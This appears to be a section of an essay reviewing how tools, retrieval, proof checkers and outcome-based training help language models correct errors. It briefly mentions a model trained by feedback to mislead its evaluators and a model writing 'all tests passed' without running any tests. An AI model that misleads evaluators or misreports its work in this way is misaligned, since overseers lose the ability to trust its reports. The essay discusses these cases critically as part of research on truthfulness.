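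Coelho Mollo and Millière also describe a more extreme case, in which millions of people wear an implant from birth. The implant, called the "sensorigraph", records everything they see, hear and feel, along with every movement they make, and a model learns to predict what comes next in the recordings. This model would have as rich a connection between words and sensations as one could ask for. But Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that this alone would give its words reference, because the model would only ever process recordings of other people's contact with the world.

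Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that the sensorigraph's recordings would contain far more information about the world than text or captioned images do, and they treat this as a difference of degree. Even if they are right, the recordings would make an enormous difference to truthfulness. A model trained on them could learn how a rope behaves under a heavy load from the experiences of thousands of people who had felt one slip or snap, though it couldn't test a new knot by tying it and pulling on it.

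## What do tools, records and real outcomes add?

Tools, records and real outcomes can expose errors that the training text alone could not. Consistent with Prediction 6, they help mostly with the facts they bear on. The main exception is that training on real outcomes also makes a model's confidence better match its accuracy on unrelated questions. None of these sources helps when a model ignores or misreads the information it receives, which happens often.

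### Inherited and live correction

A model trained on recent biology textbooks learns the right number of human chromosomes because scientists corrected the old figure, although the model took no part in the correction. Reynolds calls this inherited constraint "derivative answerability". It exists only where people corrected the text against the facts. Propagandists also revise their texts, but to persuade an audience, so a model trained on propaganda inherits revisions that were not made to fit the facts.

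Live answerability requires a way for a new discrepancy to still affect the model's output. A fixed model can't provide this by itself, so Reynolds considers the model together with the records, tools, sensors and reviewers active for a particular task. Suppose a model reports the temperature of a laboratory freezer. According to Reynolds, this arrangement can correct a new error only if it meets five conditions.

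- Target access: changes in the freezer's temperature reach the arrangement.
- Detectability: the arrangement can compare its report with some standard and register a mismatch.
- Independence: the check doesn't simply repeat the original error, as a second reading from the same faulty sensor would.
- Attribution: the mismatch is specific enough to show what needs to change.
- Effective uptake: the arrangement can change the report in time, and for the better.

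A single connected path has to meet all five conditions. If an independent monitor correctly warns that the sensor has drifted but the staff ignore every warning, the arrangement fails for lack of uptake, even if it meets the other four.

Training against a checker improves what a model learns, but the checker stops correcting the model when training ends. A model that learned arithmetic this way can't tell whether a figure someone gives it today is right. A correction in a chat usually doesn't last either, because it doesn't change the model's parameters and the next conversation starts without it.

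### A forecast still waiting for its test

Reynolds predicts that each route will help with a different problem. Retrieval, which searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the model's prompt, should help when the model lacks a record it needs. Comparing several of the model's own answers should help when they are inconsistent. Human approval should improve the model's conversation before its accuracy.

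One proposed test compares medical questions that can be answered from published guidelines with questions that depend on a measurement of a particular patient. If the theory is right, retrieval should mainly help with the guideline questions, and a measuring tool should mainly help with the patient questions. If retrieval alone helped equally with both, that would count against the theory.

Reynolds acknowledges that the test has a weakness, since anyone who thinks relevant information improves answers would predict the same result. Reynolds therefore also proposes comparing two checkers that are equally accurate and receive the same information, but differ in how much their errors overlap with the model's.

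Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and two checkers each misjudge 100 of the 1,000. A checker closely related to the model might accept 80 of the wrong answers and reject 20 right ones. An unrelated checker might accept only 10 wrong answers and reject 90 right ones. Both are 90% accurate, but the unrelated checker catches 90 errors instead of 20, with more false alarms.

So far Reynolds has run the analysis only on simulated data, to check that it can distinguish the rival accounts. The existing evidence about real systems comes from research on other questions.

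### Proofs and programs

The symbol grounding objection predicts little difficulty in mathematics, because checking a formal proof requires only manipulating symbols by rules. Mathematicians who use Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013, write each step in a formal language, and the program tests whether the step follows. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) reports that Lean reduces the need for mathematicians to check their work by hand.

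On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers, written independently in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

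A persuasive but wrong argument can fool a rater, as happened when feedback taught a model to mislead its evaluators. Persuasiveness doesn't affect whether a proof checker accepts a proof. When a model can read Lean's error messages and revise its proof, the setup meets all five of Reynolds's conditions. The checker receives the entire proof, wasn't trained on the model's training text, and reports where a step fails.

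The checker can't establish that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. If someone had left out a condition when writing the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a valid proof could have established a different and perhaps trivial result. People had to rule this out, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, which came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis before the proof existed, so probably no one fitted the statement to the proof.

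Running a program shows conclusively what it does, but not whether its output fits the facts outside it. Suppose a country raises its sales tax from 20% to 22%, and a shop's test still expects a total of 120 for goods worth 100. A program that uses the old rate passes the test but charges too little tax. Correcting the error requires a current record of the tax rate, which more tests of the same kind would not provide.

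### Newer records

Retrieval supplies such records. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave models five short extracts from news articles before asking about events later than the models' training text. The extracts raised accuracy by 9% to 18%, even though every article was published at least a month before the answer was due.

Search helped GPT-5.4 date scientific advances mainly when it could return documents newer than the model's training text. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked models when particular advances would become public, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how close it came. For advances after GPT-5.4's training text ended, searching documents from before that point improved its score by 0.07, and unrestricted search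 improved it by a further 0.44. The older documents mostly covered a period the model had already read about, while the newer ones could contain the answer.

This selective gain fits Prediction 6, but missing records weren't the only problem. Without search, GPT-5.4 could usually pick which of four approaches would lead to an advance (79.2%), yet it was right only 49.1% of the time about whether an advance would happen at all. Always answering "no" would have scored 57%. On 100 advances in AI, people who read the same evidence as GPT-4o, an older model, were right about whether they would happen 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the model. (The people took part after many of the advances had happened, though Wu and colleagues told them to skip any they recognised.)

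Retrieval can also fail while appearing to work. Reynolds gives the examples of an outdated index, an extract that cuts a record in half, and a passage that matches the question's wording but not its subject.

### When a record contradicts the model

A knowledge conflict occurs when a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a prompt stating that the capital of France is London, and cites earlier work in which models often kept to what they had memorised.

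*A Glitch in the Matrix?* (Monea, Peyrard and colleagues, 2023) measured this with Fakepedia, a collection of generated passages that are all false. One passage implies that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The models read each passage and chose between its answer and the true one. The table shows how often they chose the passage's answer, with and without an instruction to rely only on the passage.

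| Model | No instruction | Told to rely on the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 92% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 22% |
| Llama 2 13B | 70% | 84% |
| Llama 2 70B | 73% | 90% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1% | 28% |

Monea and colleagues count following the passage as success, because retrieval is meant to update a model's information. But every passage in their test was false, so GPT-4 Turbo's tendency to resist the passages made its answers more truthful. The same tendency would be harmful if the passage correctly named a company's new chief executive. Gemini 3 made this kind of error when it dismissed genuine news articles as fakes. Mistral's tendency to follow the passage is harmful when the passage is false, so neither tendency can replace a judgement about which source is more likely to be right.

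These models are old, but newer ones still have trouble when retrieved documents contradict each other. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a study in which a quarter of questions brought back contradictory evidence, even when the question was unambiguous, and another in which leading models often ignored the contradiction and answered too confidently. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models on 5,781 examples of conflict, including misinformation and outdated facts. The models still fell short, although their internal workings showed some signs of detecting the conflicts.

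A contradiction at least gives the model a reason to look further, but if every document it retrieves repeats the same falsehood, retrieval makes the falsehood seem better supported.

### Training on what happens next

No model can copy the result of next month's election from its training text, because nobody knows it yet. Researchers can train models on similar questions without waiting for the answers by using events that happened after the model's training text ended. They show the model only news from before each event, ask for a probability, and reward it according to what happened. Most use the Brier score, a penalty devised for weather forecasts. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.25.

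In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 generated ones. They tested it on 1,265 later questions, with lower scores indicating better forecasts. The original model scored 0.215. The trained model, with seven of its forecasts combined, scored 0.190, slightly better than OpenAI's much larger o1 at 0.202. Polymarket's own prices scored 0.151.

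A later experiment compared outcomes with consistency directly. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on the outcomes of about 5,000 questions generated from news. On 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus, its score improved from 0.247 to 0.179. Reducing random variation by taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model improved the score only to 0.239, and a model seven times larger scored 0.211.

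The training still relied on reports of these outcomes. In *Future-as-Label*, another language model read later news and decided whether each event had occurred. News written after an event is usually better evidence than a guess made before it, but if the news was wrong, so was the reward. Prediction 5 applies to whoever judges the outcomes, as it does to other labellers.

The questions can also give away their answers. Chandak and colleagues used a language model to draft questions from news articles, and more than 40% of the questions selected from the first drafts contained the answer. Training on such questions made the forecasting model less accurate, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

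### What the outcomes taught

Outcome training could help a model find better evidence, or draw better conclusions from it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, separated the two. They trained a model called GLM-4.5-Air to search a dated news archive and forecast the same events at several dates before the result. Its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. (Many of these questions had more than two possible answers, and the score adds up the errors on all of them, so it can exceed 0.25 by a wide margin. Giving every answer equal probability scored 0.771.)

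They then saved the articles that each version of the model had found, and had both versions forecast from each set.

| Version making the forecast | No articles | Articles the untrained version found | Articles the trained version found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| Trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Having any articles at all made the largest difference, about 0.1 for the untrained version. Training improved results by about 0.06 through better use of the same articles, and by only about 0.015 through better choice of articles. Training on outcomes therefore mainly taught the model to weigh the evidence that the articles supplied.

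Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, cite a similar finding, in which training improved forecasts by 7 points when the model had research to read and by 3 when it didn't. Their own model learned to search the web during training. Its calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and how often events occurred, fell from 0.185 to 0.128. The model's Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, but always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than both. The questions were hard, and market prices left the outcomes uncertain, yet those prices scored 0.189. Giving models access to the prices helped several times more than training did.

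One result doesn't fit Prediction 6 as neatly. Chandak and colleagues found that training on news events also improved calibration on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on two tests of academic reasoning. News from 2024 is relevant to few of those questions. The model's stated confidence had become a better guide to whether it was right, even though it hadn't gained the missing facts, so it could make more sensible choices about when to decline to answer. As with training on images, a channel can improve how a model uses its knowledge, even on subjects far from those the channel covers.

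A model trained on accurate outcomes can still become overconfident if the training method handles them badly. A common method compares several forecasts for the same question and divides their rewards by how much the rewards vary. In the 2025 experiment, Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with this division, compared with 7.9% without it. One forecast assigned a 0% chance to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" 20 times at a press event.

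Ye and colleagues worked out why. If an event has a true probability *q*, this step changes the forecast that training favours to approximately

(*q*/σ₁) / [*q*/σ₁ + (1 − *q*)/σ₀]

where σ₁ is how much the rewards vary if the event happens and σ₀ is how much they vary if it doesn't. Suppose *q* is 0.9 and the model's forecasts are already close to 0.9. Small changes in such a forecast affect the Brier score about nine times as much if the event doesn't happen, so σ₀ is about nine times σ₁. The formula then gives 0.988, and training pushes a correct forecast of 90% towards 99%. Removing the division fixes the problem.

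### One false report, channel by channel

Suppose a town council announces that a bridge reopened on Monday after repairs, but inspectors found a fault that morning and kept the bridge shut. Local news sites copy the announcement, which is consistent with all the other information a model has about the repairs. On Tuesday, a driver asks the model whether the bridge is open.

| Channel | What reaches the model | Does it expose the error? |
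|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers | Several answers that agree | No, because they all rely on the same announcement |
| Proof checker | Confirmation that a conclusion follows from the announcement | No, because the announcement is a premise |
| Running code | The correct number of days since Monday | No, because the calculation doesn't depend on the bridge |
| News search | Ten copies of the announcement | No, because the council's mistake is in all ten |
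| Bus company's records | Buses still taking the diversion | Probably, because an open bridge would have changed their route |
| Traffic counter on the bridge | No vehicles since Monday | Yes, if the counter works |

A current webcam image could do the same job as the counter. The bus records show that retrieval can expose the error, as long as it finds a document whose author didn't rely on the council.

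The effect of training on outcomes depends on which source the trainers use to check them. Suppose the model says on Sunday that the bridge is 95% likely to reopen on Monday. If the trainers check news sites that report it reopened, the penalty is 0.05², or 0.0025, and training rewards the model for relying on the announcement. If they check a traffic counter that shows the bridge is still closed, the penalty is 0.95², or about 0.90. Over many cases like the second, the model might learn that a fifth of the reopenings the council announces fall through, and say 80% next time. But it still couldn't tell which ones would fall through without information that depends on the state of the bridge itself.

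### Is a tool's output only more text?

As a defender of the objection could point out, the traffic counter and the news sites both send the model strings of characters. But the counter's string is more useful because it depends on whether the bridge is open. If the bridge had been open, the counter would have shown thousands of vehicles instead of none, while the news sites would have published the same announcement either way.

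In terms of the two-world argument, the counter lets us distinguish two worlds that look the same in the news. If the counter has a 98% chance of reading zero when the bridge is shut and a 1% chance when it is open, because counters sometimes break, then a zero reading multiplies the odds that the bridge is shut by 98. An eleventh copy of the announcement barely changes those odds. Reynolds makes this point about Bender and Koller's octopus and Mandelkern and Linzen's Izzy, who both depend on a stream of messages: "What isn't on the wire can't correct what is."

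Ordinary training text also passes this test for many facts, such as which city is the capital of France. When someone asks a question, a tool can make the answer depend on facts that the training text missed or that have changed since. But the reported result has to come from the tool. A model can write "all tests passed" without running any tests, and it would have written the same words if the program were broken.

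This reply answers only the complaint about evidence. Putnam's permutation could reassign what "vehicle" and "bridge" refer to without changing any reading on the counter, so the readings can't show that the model's words refer to the right things. The driver can still rely on the counter's reading of zero, because that reading depends on whether anything has crossed the bridge.
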